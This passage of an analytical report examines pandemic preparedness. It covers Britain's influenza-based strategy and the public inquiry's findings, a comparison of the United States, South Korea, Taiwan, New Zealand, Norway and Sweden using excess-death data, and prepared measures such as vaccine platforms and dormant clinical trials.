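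Hallett blames "groupthink" among advisers and ministers' failure to question them enough. The evidence she collected suggests that this is only part of the explanation, because at least one very senior adviser did object and no one was obliged to change the strategy in response. In October 2013 Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister that officials used the risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but unevenly for preventing them. He raised the point twice with Cabinet Office officials in 2014, and told the inquiry that he had begun to sound "like a broken record".

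Britain's second place on the GHS Index may also have made a review seem less urgent. Hallett points out that being well prepared meant being ready to carry out the 2011 strategy, whose main purpose was to manage the sick and the dead.

### January to March 2020

The table compares the main steps of the British response with what the 2011 strategy would have had officials do.

| Date in 2020 | What happened | The 2011 strategy |
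|---|---|---|
| 23 January | The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, set up after Exercise Cygnus, meets | Gather intelligence from countries already affected |
| 31 January | England confirms its first two cases; health teams trace their contacts | Find, isolate and study early cases |
| 3 March | The government publishes an action plan with the stages contain, delay, research and mitigate | Five phases under other names |
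| 12 March | Officials stop tracing contacts in the community and test mainly hospital patients; people with symptoms must stay at home | Move from finding cases to treating them once the virus is spreading widely |
| 16 March | The prime minister advises everyone to avoid non-essential contact and travel | Encourage healthy people to live normally |
| 20 March | Schools close to most pupils; pubs and restaurants close | Close schools widely only if the impact is very high; impose no restrictions on gatherings |
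| 23 March | The prime minister orders people to stay at home | Rely on voluntary compliance |

Hallett found that when the pandemic struck, the government effectively abandoned the strategy for a new and untested approach instead of adapting it. Hancock said this was because the strategy was "woefully inadequate". The dates suggest that the break came later than Hallett's account implies. Until 12 March, the response followed much the same course as the 2011 strategy, whether or not officials were working from the document. Ending community tracing once the virus was widespread was what the 2011 planners had intended. The government then reversed the strategy's main assumptions within 11 days.

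The government had no prepared alternative to the measures in its influenza strategy. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that lockdown was "an ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time". There were no guidelines on when to start one and no clear expectation of what it would achieve. Ministers had to weigh the harm it would do to schoolchildren, businesses and people living alone while the emergency was under way. Officials did reuse some earlier work, including the draft pandemic law that became the Coronavirus Act.

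The inquiry's Module 2 report of November 2025 cited modelling in which a lockdown on 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the actual one, would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%. The inquiry also found that the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if the government had introduced milder restrictions before 16 March.

These figures measure the harm done by acting late, and the lack of a usable plan was only one cause of the delay. Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, said that a shortage of data had left the government "flying more blind than you would wish to". A government with a good plan could still have misjudged how fast the virus was spreading. But once it knew, it would have had some idea of what to do, and would not have had to design the measures while deciding whether to use them.

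### Wrong disease, wrong aim or too little preparation?

Three explanations for the failure recur in the testimony, and each implies a different remedy. If planners chose the wrong disease, they should plan for more diseases. If they chose the wrong aim, planning for more diseases would not help unless they also prepared to stop transmission. If they neglected a reasonable plan, it needs more money and practice.

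There is good evidence that influenza was a poor model for COVID-19. The stockpiled antivirals did not treat the new disease, and the arguments against contact tracing relied on influenza's short incubation period. Woolhouse thought it was right to worry about influenza, but said that a response designed for it "did not work out well in practice" against a different respiratory virus.

Hancock insisted that the wrong aim mattered much more. He called it a "flawed doctrine" to plan for the disastrous effects of a pandemic instead of preventing them. His testimony should be treated with some caution, because blaming an old doctrine draws attention away from his own decisions in 2020. He had also been in charge of the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic without changing it, and Hallett holds him partly responsible for its flaws. But Hunt agreed with him, and Hunt is a more credible witness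 because he was criticising a strategy he had been in charge of himself, for longer than anyone else.

Whitty, the chief medical officer in 2020, said he "half" agreed. He thought officials had not thought enough about how to stop a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, but had also needed a practical plan in case everything else failed. John Edmunds, who models infectious diseases, traced the problem to the worst-case scenario for influenza, which was largely a forecast of what would happen if nobody intervened. Planners had then designed their response around the number of deaths in that forecast.

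Planners gave up on stopping a pandemic virus partly because they were thinking of influenza. They might well have decided differently if they had been planning for a slower virus. They were probably too pessimistic even about influenza. Seasonal influenza almost disappeared from Britain in the winter of 2020 to 2021, while restrictions on contact were in force. A new strain would be harder to stop because fewer people would be immune, but the experience suggests that distancing can do far more against influenza than the strategy assumed.

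A lack of money and practice better explains other failures, in which the government did not carry out what it had intended to do. Hospitals and care homes had almost no spare capacity, and Davies testified that the NHS had been full every winter for more than a decade. Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior official, said that Britain never ran out of protective equipment nationally but that individual places did. Hancock said that getting supplies out of the stockpiles quickly had been difficult.

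More money for the 2011 strategy would have bought more antivirals, hospital beds and mortuary space, but not a mass testing system, because the strategy did not include one. The strategy's wrong aim is therefore the best explanation for what Britain lacked in March 2020, although planners might have noticed the mistake more easily if they had considered more than one disease.

### Could officials have adapted it?

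Before 2020, officials used the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything" to argue that an influenza plan would serve for other diseases. In the strategy, the Department of Health wrote that its plans could be adapted to another infectious disease, such as SARS spreading in health care settings. It also told planners to prepare for milder pandemics as well as the worst case, and to adjust their response as evidence came in.

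Hallett accepted that the slogan might have been true in principle, but argued that the strategy should have been flexible enough for the pandemic that came, and that its abandonment showed it was not. This argument is not quite conclusive, since she also found that the strategy was never properly tested. If ministers discarded it without trying to adapt it, nobody can know how well an adapted version would have worked.

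Her stronger point is that the strategy left out isolating patients and tracing their contacts, which were already routine in NHS England's programme for small outbreaks of dangerous diseases. Wormald said that the programme and the strategy ran "in parallel". If planners had combined the two, they would have had to ask how to enlarge the programme. Officials could have rewritten the strategy in a week in February 2020, but they could not have created laboratories and a large tracing workforce in that time.

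Hallett also thought the strategy gave ministers too few options. It had a table of "proportionate" responses to pandemics of low, moderate and high impact, but this mostly described what would happen to services. In the most severe case, for example, hospitals would provide only emergency care, and the public would receive advice on reducing transmission. She wanted planners to consider diseases that kill from 0.01% to 10% or more of the people who catch them. For each, they would list possible measures with their benefits, costs and side effects, so that ministers could choose between options that had already been examined.

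Several witnesses instead emphasised flexibility. Wormald said the department had been "overreliant on plans, period", and that it now thinks more about flexible capabilities it can combine to suit the disease. Vallance said it was impossible to have a specific response ready for every eventuality, and Whitty also favoured building blocks over detailed plans. Clara Swinson, the health department's director general for global and public health, said the department had expected to deal with unknown threats through research, scientific advice and flexible resources.

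This position fits the evidence, though it is also convenient for officials whose plan had failed. A laboratory network is useful against many viruses, unlike a stockpile of influenza drugs. Hallett warned against being too prescriptive about what a future pandemic will require. She also agreed with two expert witnesses that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown pathogen on this scale. The remaining disagreement is about how far officials should plan in advance when to use each capability. Britain's experience supports at least some such planning, because even with more laboratories in March 2020, the government would still have had no agreed view on when restrictions were justified.

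### What has replaced it

Hallett made ten recommendations. Besides those on exercises, she called for a ministerial committee chaired by the prime minister or their deputy, and an end to the system in which one department leads on each emergency. She wanted officials to assess a range of scenarios instead of a single worst case, and to reconsider the national strategy at least every three years. She also wanted outside "red teams" to challenge official advice and a new independent statutory body to advise on preparedness.

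Some changes had begun before Hallett reported. The 2022 edition of the national risk assessment included more general pandemic scenarios, which she welcomed as work in progress. In its response to her report, the government promised a new strategy.

The result was the UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), published in March. Until then, the influenza strategy had remained Britain's official pandemic strategy, six years after ministers gave up on it. The new strategy sets out principles endorsed by all four governments and a programme of improvements for England, which the government aims to complete by 2030. The UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* puts the investment at around £1 billion. The strategy's subtitle, "building our capabilities", reflects the preference that Wormald and Vallance had expressed, and the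 UK government (2026) describes the aim as adapting to future threats, "not just preparing for the pandemic we just had".

The Faculty of Public Health, the professional body for public health specialists, called the strategy an important step forward (FPH, 2026). It also asked for clearer governance and lasting support for the workforce, both areas the inquiry had found weak in the old system. As of late 2026, the government has more than three years left to build the capabilities it has promised for England.

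## Plans in use elsewhere: the United States, East Asia, New Zealand and Norway

Britain entered 2020 with a plan that had the wrong aim and then did badly, but its case alone is not enough to tell whether better planning would have changed the result. Countries whose results did not match the quality of their plans are more informative. The United States had highly rated plans and did worse than almost any other rich country. New Zealand and Norway had influenza-based plans much like Britain's and did well. South Korea and Taiwan, which had rewritten their laws and procedures in response to recent epidemics, also did well.

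Chinese officials reported the Wuhan pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. By 9 April 2020, 100 days later, all five governments had made the decisions that set their approach for the rest of the year.

### How many people died

Levitt, Zonta and Ioannidis (2023), in *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021*, compared 33 high-income countries with reliable records of deaths by age group. To avoid relying on a single baseline, they used every run of one or more consecutive years from 2009 to 2019, which gave 66 baselines. The table gives excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 as a percentage of expected deaths. A negative figure means that fewer people died than expected.

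| Country | Rank on the 2019 GHS Index | Excess deaths, recent years weighted most | Range over the 66 baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | +17.7% | +14.4% to +18.7% |
| United Kingdom | 2 | +7.1% | −1.2% to +10.1% |
| Sweden | 7 | −0.7% | −12.4% to +4.2% |
| South Korea | 9 | −5.8% | −24.7% to −1.2% |
| Norway | 16 | −3.9% | −16.0% to −1.4% |
| New Zealand | 35 | −6.1% | −15.5% to −4.2% |

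South Korea's range is so wide because its death rate had fallen by about 23% over the decade, so mortality in almost any later year looks low against a baseline from 2009. Levitt and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences, so the table cannot show whether New Zealand did better than South Korea or Norway. The American result is much firmer, because the United States had the highest excess of all 33 countries with 50 of the baselines and never ranked lower than fourth.

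Taiwan is not among the 33, but *Excess mortality in Russia and its regions compared to high income countries* lists it with South Korea, New Zealand and Norway among the places where mortality did not rise in 2020. *Lessons learned and lessons missed* shows that outcomes also differed before mass vaccination. Over the 52 weeks it covers, American deaths were at least 20% above normal, while South Korea and Norway had no detectable change and New Zealand had fewer deaths than usual.

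Some of the American excess probably has causes that predate the pandemic. According to *Excess US Deaths Before, During, and After the COVID-19 Pandemic*, about 14.7 million more Americans died between 1980 and 2023 than would have died at the rates of other rich countries. Levitt and colleagues compare each country with its own past, so their figures do not directly include this long-standing disadvantage. But a less healthy population would have suffered more from the virus even with the same response.

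### The United States: good documents, little follow-through

American planners were well ahead of British ones on distancing. In its 2007 guidance, CDC sorted influenza pandemics into five categories of severity. For the worst two, it recommended closing schools for up to 12 weeks, cancelling large gatherings and asking the households of sick people to stay at home. In 2017, CDC revised this guidance and HHS updated its 2005 influenza plan. The updated plan covered diagnostic tests, respirators and hospital capacity as well as vaccines.

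The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, had its own playbook. Its staff wrote the 69-page document in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and included new coronaviruses among the threats. It consists largely of questions for officials to answer as an outbreak grows. One is whether health workers have enough protective equipment and, if not, whether to release more from the national stockpile. Officials were also supposed to consider asking for emergency money and using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct what factories make.

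Former officials said they had briefed the Trump administration on the playbook in 2017. When reporters asked about it in March 2020, the administration replied that newer biodefence policies had replaced it. The White House asked Congress for emergency money on 24 February 2020, five weeks after the first confirmed American case. It first used the Act to compel a manufacturer on 27 March.

The worst early failure was in testing. FDA, the drug regulator, authorised CDC's test on 4 February, and CDC sent kits to state laboratories that week. Many got inconclusive results because one component was faulty. The two agencies did not let laboratories leave that component out until 26 February. Hospital and commercial laboratories could not easily fill the gap, because FDA required emergency authorisation for tests they could normally have developed and used on their own. It relaxed the rule on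 29 February. Bhojwani (2022), a health care consultant who helped to set up mass testing, argues in *Countries Will Need a More Nimble Response to the Next Pandemic* that giving CDC sole responsibility for the test delayed testing by several weeks.

The influenza plans had also relied on CDC to develop a test and supply it to the states. This had worked in 2009, when CDC began shipping influenza kits just over two weeks after identifying the virus. Planners had foreseen the need for a test but seem to have given little thought to what would happen if CDC's did not work.

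Officials foresaw the mask shortage. The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, gave out about 85 million N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air) during the 2009 pandemic, and successive governments never replaced most of them. In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million, or about 0.3% of the 3.5 billion that HHS estimated health workers would need in a severe pandemic.

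Responsibility for the response also changed repeatedly. The health secretary led the White House task force from 29 January and the vice president from 26 February, and in mid-March the disaster agency FEMA took over coordinating operations. Governors held most of the legal powers to close schools and businesses. Participants in the 2019 Crimson Contagion exercise had experienced the same confusion over who was in charge.

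The National Academies' *Future Planning for the Public Health Emergency Preparedness Enterprise* (2023) records a workshop at which several people who had worked on American preparedness tried to explain why it failed. Ali Khan, dean of public health at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, said that the country knew the gaps in its plans but never fully implemented the plans or took them seriously. Jennifer Nuzzo of the GHS Index described health departments that said they had a vaccine distribution plan somewhere, but that the person in charge of it had left. Before COVID-19, she said, some departments could not afford to trace contacts even in small measles outbreaks.

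Khan also thought that the United States had taken the wrong approach by treating the virus like influenza, looking for outbreaks without trying to find and prevent every case, whereas South Korea treated it like SARS. This problem is separate from his first complaint and would need a different remedy. If officials had carried out the influenza plans perfectly, health workers would have had more masks and Americans might have begun distancing sooner. The White House did not ask the whole country to avoid gatherings and work from home until 16 March, although CDC had recommended distancing for a severe pandemic since 2007. But the country would still not have had mass testing and tracing, because the plans did not aim to stop transmission.

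Glock (2022) argues in *A Planning Pandemic* that the United States had too many plans rather than too few. Federal grants often require states and cities to write them, and Congress demands about 4,200 reports and plans from federal agencies, up from fewer than 500 in the 1960s. Many of these seem to go unread. Glock is right that the United States did not lack plans, and a plan written to qualify for a grant may well go unused. But the mask shortage is poor evidence for his view that planning itself is ineffective, because the government knew what it needed and did not buy it.

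Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, told the workshop that Chicago had used preparedness money from the same federal programmes to buy supplies and build a coalition of hospitals and public agencies. During the pandemic, officials could see on one screen where every ventilator was, and hospitals transferred patients according to need.

### South Korea and Taiwan: reforms after MERS and SARS

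In May 2015, a traveller returned to South Korea from the Middle East with MERS. The outbreak that followed infected 186 people, most of them in hospitals, and killed 38. For more than two weeks the government refused to name the affected hospitals, which caused a public outcry. During Taiwan's SARS outbreak in 2003, the authorities sealed a Taipei hospital with about a thousand staff and patients inside.

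Both governments changed their laws and institutions afterwards. The table shows some of the arrangements in place before 2020 and how quickly officials used them. South Korea confirmed its first case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020 and Taiwan on 21 January.

| Arrangement | Use in 2020 | Days after the first case |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea: emergency approval of new tests (2016) | Officials met test makers on 27 January and approved the first kit on 4 February | 7 and 15 |
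| South Korea: power to obtain patients' phone locations and card payments (2015) | Investigators used it from the start; software to automate the requests followed on 26 March | 0 and 66 |
| South Korea: four-level alert scale for any new disease | Second level on 20 January, third on 27 January, highest on 23 February | 0, 7 and 34 |
| Taiwan: health inspections of arriving flights | Officials boarded planes from Wuhan from 31 December | 21 days before |
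| Taiwan: central epidemic command, with permanent premises since 2004 | The government activated it on 20 January | 1 day before |

The most direct comparison between South Korea and the United States is in how they approved tests. Both regulators had the power to approve a test quickly in an emergency, which American law had allowed since 2004. South Korean officials used this power to bring in private companies before the country had five confirmed cases. The way the FDA used it kept most private laboratories from testing until the end of February. By 1 March, South Korea had tested more than 90,000 people and the United States a few thousand at most.

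Bhojwani concludes from this contrast that countries should invest in the ability to adapt rather than in very detailed plans. But South Korea was able to adapt quickly because officials had written the approval procedure four years earlier and knew which companies to call.

South Korea needed the capacity almost at once. On 18 February, doctors found a case in Daegu that led them to a large outbreak in a religious group. Daily cases peaked at about 900 at the end of the month and fell below 100 by mid-March, without a national lockdown. But in early March about 2,000 patients in Daegu were waiting at home for a hospital bed, and some died waiting. The government then opened dormitories and training centres for people with mild symptoms, an arrangement it had to devise during the outbreak. The use of tracing powers also compromised some patients' privacy. Local governments published patients'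 movements in such detail that neighbours could identify some of them, and the national human rights commission objected.

Taiwan's command centre banned the export of masks on 24 January and began rationing them through the national insurance system on 6 February. On 27 January, officials linked insurance records with travel records so that doctors could see whether a patient had recently been in China. They had not planned this step, but it depended on an existing database and an insurance card that nearly everyone already had. Taiwan recorded no local infections between 12 April and 22 December 2020. It was slower to vaccinate, and more than 800 people died in 2021 after an outbreak that began when only about 1% of the population had received a first dose.

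### A better plan, more practice or fresher memories?

The epidemics that led to these reforms also gave officials experience and left the public with frightening memories, so it is hard to know whether the reforms, the experience or the memories mattered most.

Practice helped South Korea. On 17 December 2019, its disease control agency held a table-top exercise about a family who fell ill with an unexplained pneumonia after a trip to China. The participants worked out how to test for a coronavirus that nobody had yet identified, and their method was in use within weeks. The timing was lucky, but the agency ran the exercise because its experience with MERS had left it worried about such a case.

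Memory of earlier outbreaks is probably much of the reason many people in both places wore masks and avoided crowds before any government told them to. Rose and colleagues found that countries with experience of SARS or MERS had a temporary advantage. That would be consistent with habits that fade, but the early use of prepared laws and laboratories could also explain it.

Canada had an epidemic and reformed after it, but that was evidently not enough to keep its excess mortality as low as South Korea's. SARS killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, and the government created a national public health agency the next year. Excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 was still 2.8% in Canada, compared with −5.8% in South Korea on the same measure.

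The law best explains the speed of testing in South Korea, since public caution could not have got a test licensed within 15 days. It is much harder to tell how many lives were saved by testing and how many by people's own precautions. Memory of MERS may have mattered most before the pandemic, by making voters and legislators willing to accept intrusive tracing powers. American officials might have found it very difficult to pass a similar law in 2016.

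### New Zealand: an influenza plan and a change of aim

New Zealand's health ministry published an influenza plan in 2017 that was intended for use in "any pandemic event". Its response stages began with "keep it out" and "stamp it out", then moved on to "manage it". *Preparing for the next pandemic* (French, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) explains that the planners assumed influenza could not be eliminated, and did not recognise that a good public health response might change the whole course of an epidemic.

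New Zealand confirmed its first case on 28 February 2020. On 14 March the government ordered nearly all arrivals to self-isolate, and on 19 March it closed the border to most non-residents. It adopted elimination as its strategy on 23 March and began a strict lockdown two days later. French and colleagues describe New Zealand as the first country to adopt an explicit elimination strategy. On 9 April the prime minister announced that everyone entering the country would go into supervised quarantine.

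Writers disagree about whether this meant abandoning the plan. *Non-pharmaceutical strategies win coronavirus disease 2019 battle in New Zealand* credits the influenza plan with informing the main measures, whereas Kvalsvig and Baker (2021), in *How Aotearoa New Zealand rapidly revised its Covid-19 response strategy*, emphasise how long it took people to realise that the new disease needed a different approach from influenza. The Royal Commission, the country's official inquiry, published its first report in 2024. According to The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, it found that the plan was useful in the "keep it out" and "stamp it out" stages but that its designers had not made it easy to adapt later. These accounts are compatible, because ministers used the plan's opening stages and then refused to move to "manage it", the stage its designers had thought inevitable.

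They had good reasons to refuse. *The End of the Elimination Strategy* lists the country's remoteness, the late arrival of the virus and its longer incubation period. Ministers had also seen China suppress an epidemic and Italy lose control of one.

A low opinion of the country's preparedness may also have helped. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* reports the microbiologist Siouxsie Wiles's view that New Zealand's poor showing on the GHS Index encouraged the lockdown. Officials knew that testing and hospital capacity were weak, so "we couldn't just rely on testing and contact tracing". This is one scientist's explanation after the event, but it is plausible. A high rank may have had the opposite effect on British ministers.

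In *Going hard and early*, Cumming (2021) judged that New Zealand was poorly prepared for a pandemic but made policy nimbly. French and colleagues found that the poor preparation made the response less effective and less fair. They also found that Māori and Pacific people had lower vaccination rates until the government funded Māori and Pacific health providers to deliver the vaccine.

The second part of the inquiry covered February 2021 to October 2022. *Whītiki Aotearoa* (NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, 2026) concludes that New Zealand did well overall and that elimination saved many lives, but that the government was too slow to adapt to later variants. It gave up elimination only in late 2021, when the more contagious Delta variant was already spreading, and kept Auckland under lockdown for more than three months.

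RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026) reports the commissioners' finding that officials should have begun work on a successor to elimination much earlier in 2021 and considered what to do about new strains or an outbreak they could not contain. They had not looked at alternatives, and by the time they needed one it was hard to stop and think. The 2017 planners had prepared for an epidemic they could not stop, but ministers in 2021 had not. The commissioners recommend that any future government present elimination as temporary from the beginning.

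They also ask for clear pandemic legislation because, according to NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, most of what a future pandemic will require "needs to be developed beforehand". In July 2026, ministers accepted all 63 recommendations from the two reports in some form, but only 21 in full. The New Zealand Government's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026) announces a review of the existing Health Act instead of a separate pandemic law. It also stresses the findings most critical of the previous government, which the ministers' opponents led, and says little about the commissioners' favourable overall verdict.

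### Norway: poorly prepared, with a good result

Norway's government appointed a commission, Koronakommisjonen, in April 2020, during the first wave. *Kommisjonens hovedbudskap* (2021), a summary of the commission's first report, concludes that the authorities handled the pandemic well overall but were not prepared for it, even though they knew that a pandemic was the most likely national crisis and would have the worst consequences.

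Under Norway's national influenza plan, the government would not impose intrusive measures, and much of the population would catch the virus. The planners advised against closing borders, quarantining suspected cases and testing arrivals on a large scale. Norwegian law allowed the authorities to close schools and businesses, but no scenario, plan or exercise had included such closures. The health directorate had warned of shortages of protective equipment after SARS in 2003 and after Ebola in 2015, but the government had not built a reserve.

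On 12 March 2020, 15 days after the first confirmed case, the directorate closed schools and many businesses. Koronakommisjonen thought it was right to act without waiting for more evidence, but criticised how the authorities had made the decision. The public health institute had warned in late January that the epidemic would reach Norway, and the directorate had been discussing closures since mid-February, so it had time to consult other sectors. The directorate left no written record of how it chose the measures. The commissioners could not say whether it had chosen the right ones, and thought the cabinet should have made such an important decision itself.

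The Norwegian Government largely accepted this in a statement to parliament in 2021. It said the decisions that did most to help Norway fare better than other countries were "not in line with or based on existing plans". It also cautioned that planners can put a lot of effort into very elaborate scenarios for a crisis that differs from the one that comes.

Norway was better prepared than these statements suggest. Its infection control act gave national and local authorities enough power to respond, and municipalities were already responsible for tracing and quarantine. A 2019 review of medicine supplies helped the country avoid running out, and officials had already identified which public functions had to keep going. In 2019 the government had also adopted a general plan for severe infectious diseases, separate from the influenza plan. The commissioners also credit public trust, without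 which the measures could not have worked. However, Norway lacked equipment and had not prepared for a long shutdown.

Improvisation worked less well for Norway later in the pandemic. When a new wave began in Europe in the autumn of 2020, the government had no plan for infections arriving from abroad. It had relaxed restrictions one at a time without considering the combined effect. In its second report, published in 2022, the commission found that hospitals had not been ready for the number of intensive care patients. Still, the Coronavirus Special Committee, which later carried out an official review of the period up to October 2022, agreed that Norway had generally managed the pandemic well and had relatively low mortality.

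By 2021, the government had the opposite problem, too much equipment. It told parliament that the national stockpile held enough respiratory protection for an estimated 400 years of normal use, and enough eye protection for more than 2,000 years.

### What five cases can support, and the Swedish exception

Comparing a few countries is a good way to refute sweeping claims. Norway and New Zealand, for example, show that a government can do well after departing from its plan. Unlike a correlation across 180 countries, such a comparison can also trace a particular measure, such as South Korea's approval of tests, from its origin to its use.

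This comparison cannot show how many lives a measure saved. New Zealand and Taiwan are islands, and South Korea is effectively one because its only land border is closed. Norway and New Zealand confirmed their first cases about five weeks after the United States did, which gave them time to learn from others. Norwegians also have unusually high trust in their government and each other. Any of these advantages might explain part of what looks like good crisis management. The five cases are also well known, and choosing different countries could lead to a different conclusion. Many governments in eastern Europe departed from their influenza plans in spring 2020, much as Norway did, and had very high mortality by the end of 2021.

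Sweden is the hardest case to explain by saying that countries did well because they followed a good plan or abandoned a bad one. Its government stayed closer to the influenza approach than its neighbours did, keeping schools open for younger children and relying mainly on voluntary advice. According to *The aftermath of COVID-19*, Sweden had by far the highest excess mortality of four Nordic countries in 2020, but the lowest in both 2021 and 2022. Over the three years, its excess mortality was similar to that of Norway and Denmark and about half that of Finland.

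Part of the explanation may be that some of the frail people who died in Sweden in 2020 would otherwise have died in the next two years. Norway's excess deaths came later. *Sex differences in excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* also describes Norway as having had few restrictions, so the two countries may have differed less after the first months than their reputations suggest. The delay could still have benefited Norwegians despite the similar totals, because a three-year total counts a death in April 2020 and one in late 2022 alike, although the second person lived more than two years longer and could get a vaccine.

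## Measures prepared in advance that were used

An off-the-shelf measure is a specific tool, draft law, protocol or agreement finished before a crisis so that it is ready to use. Following a single measure from preparation to use, as with South Korea's emergency approval of tests, is often more revealing than comparing whole countries, which rarely shows which parts of their advance work helped. The best-documented examples are British, because the public inquiry has released many internal papers.

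### Vaccines

A new vaccine typically takes ten years or more to develop. Chinese scientists published the genome of SARS-CoV-2 on 10 January 2020, and the first American volunteer received a vaccine against it on 16 March, 66 days later. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, American government researchers took about 20 months to reach the same stage.

Earlier work on the spike protein saved some of this time. The spike is the part of a coronavirus that attaches to human cells, and vaccines train the immune system to recognise it. The spike changes shape as the virus enters a cell, and antibodies against the earlier shape protect best. In 2017, researchers studying MERS showed that they could lock the spike in the earlier shape by replacing two of its building blocks. In January 2020, they made the same two changes to the spike of the new virus. The American company Moderna, which was already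 working with some of these researchers on a MERS vaccine, used this design, as did Pfizer and BioNTech.

Vaccine platforms saved more time. A platform is a standard carrier into which developers insert genetic instructions for a new target, so each disease does not need a new manufacturing process. Moderna's carrier was messenger RNA (mRNA), which developers had tested in people for several years, though no regulator had licensed an mRNA product. Influenza research also contributed, since Pfizer and BioNTech had been working together on an mRNA influenza vaccine since 2018.

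The Oxford vaccine used ChAdOx1, a chimpanzee adenovirus that scientists had altered so it could not reproduce. Gilbert (2025) writes in *Witness Statement of Professor Dame Sarah Gilbert* that she had worked with this platform since 2012. By April 2020, researchers had begun or completed 12 early trials of ChAdOx1 vaccines against various diseases. Gilbert had applied in 2016 for British funding for a MERS vaccine, after the Ebola epidemic led governments to list dangerous viruses that had no vaccine. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, later supported the MERS work and vaccines against the Lassa and Nipah viruses.

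A single dose of the MERS vaccine had protected monkeys and produced the desired immune response in people. Gilbert's team already knew what dose of a ChAdOx1 vaccine to give, so they could skip the usual stage of starting with a low dose and increasing it. They finished designing the COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January and gave the first trial dose on 23 April, 104 days after the virus's genome was published.

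The team also used an unfunded plan for getting a vaccine into trials faster. They had worked it out while writing a proposal, led by Gilbert, for responding to "disease X", an unknown future pathogen. CEPI had requested such proposals but rejected theirs. Normally the team would wait for the results of each safety test before starting the next stage of manufacture, and the tests for bacterial contamination alone take three weeks. In 2020 they started the next stage without waiting, accepting that they might have to throw a batch away.

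Gilbert is describing her own work, but the dates are a matter of record. The early groundwork mostly explains the first 104 days. The British regulator approved the vaccine on 30 December, after another 251 days of trials, manufacturing and review. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett credits the vaccine programme's success partly to temporary taskforces, the government's willingness to fund development at risk, and the regulator's new ways of working. The epidemic also sped up the trials, because researchers can tell whether a vaccine works only where people are catching the disease.

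Britain had done much less to prepare for vaccine production. Alexandra Jones, a senior official, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that before the pandemic the country had limited capacity to manufacture vaccines and none for mRNA vaccines.

### Research studies kept in reserve

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, British researchers set up new studies quickly, but some finished too late to affect treatment because they first had to get money and ethical approval. Results from a study already funded in 2008, however, came out within weeks of the first British cases. The National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), a public funder, therefore paid researchers in 2012 to get permissions for a set of studies, test the methods and then put the studies on hold until a pandemic.

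Keeping the dormant studies ready took work, according to *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Beever and colleagues, 2019). Hospital research offices regularly tried to close them. One study relied on a records system that family doctors were abandoning, so it had to add a second system. The team behind a steroid trial rehearsed activating it and asked for a deputy for every key person, including the trial's leader.

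Simpson, Thomas and colleagues (2020) report in *The UK hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* that researchers activated eight of nine studies for COVID-19. They had been asked in 2018 to adapt the studies to other new infections. The first to start was a telephone survey of the public's knowledge and behaviour. According to the government's 2020 review of lessons from the Cygnus exercise, officials held the survey as a "sleeping contract", one of several they had checked after the exercise. Another team adapted a model of influenza epidemics to forecast demand for intensive care.

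Of these measures, the ISARIC protocol was the least tied to influenza. An international research consortium had written it with WHO as a standard way to collect data and samples from hospital patients with any severe new infection. It received British ethical approval in 2013. By 31 March 2020, British hospitals had enrolled more than 3,250 COVID-19 patients, and the researchers were sending automated analyses to the government's scientific advisers.

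The ninth study would have used blood samples to find out how many people had caught the virus. It depended on the Health Survey for England, which cancelled its home visits because of social distancing. Simpson, Beever and colleagues had pointed out this dependence the year before. The national statistics office had to set up a new infection survey that spring.

The researchers who reported these activations ran the studies themselves and wrote when several had barely begun. Activating a study does not mean it was useful, but at least one clearly was. In February 2021, a Scottish system designed to measure the effects of influenza vaccines produced some of the first national estimates of how well COVID-19 vaccines kept people out of hospital.

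### Did a dormant trial speed up RECOVERY?

RECOVERY was a British trial that compared several existing drugs with usual care in hospital patients. In *RECOVERY trial*, an article in *The BMJ*, Martin Landray, one of its two leaders, recalls writing the protocol on a Tuesday and submitting it for ethical approval that Friday. The first patient joined on 19 March 2020, nine days after the protocol was written. Oxford Population Health reports that 176 hospitals enrolled more than 10,000 patients in two months. On 16 June, the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths, by about a third among patients on ventilators.

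Simpson, Thomas and colleagues describe the dexamethasone part of RECOVERY as "effectively an adaptation" of ASAP, the dormant steroid trial. Both trials used 6 milligrams of dexamethasone a day, and Wei Shen Lim, who led ASAP, became one of RECOVERY's senior researchers.

RECOVERY was also fast for other reasons. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces its design to ISIS-2, a heart attack trial of the 1980s whose organisers kept the extra work for hospital staff to a minimum. Pharmaceutical Technology points to flexible regulators and to lessons from Ebola, when trials had started too late. ASAP had a more elaborate design, in which half the patients, across just over 40 hospitals, would have received a placebo without their doctors knowing which treatment each patient was getting.

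ASAP might also have been too small. It planned to recruit 2,200 patients, whereas 6,425 took part in RECOVERY's dexamethasone comparison, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*. In that comparison, 25.7% of patients died with usual care and 22.9% with dexamethasone, a difference of 2.8 percentage points. With 1,100 patients in each group, the standard error of such a difference (its typical random variation) would be:

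√(0.257 × 0.743 / 1,100 + 0.229 × 0.771 / 1,100) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

The difference would then be only about 1.5 standard errors, and researchers usually require about 2 to rule out chance, so on deaths alone the prepared trial could easily have missed a treatment that worked. ASAP would also have counted admissions to intensive care, which might have made the benefit easier to detect.

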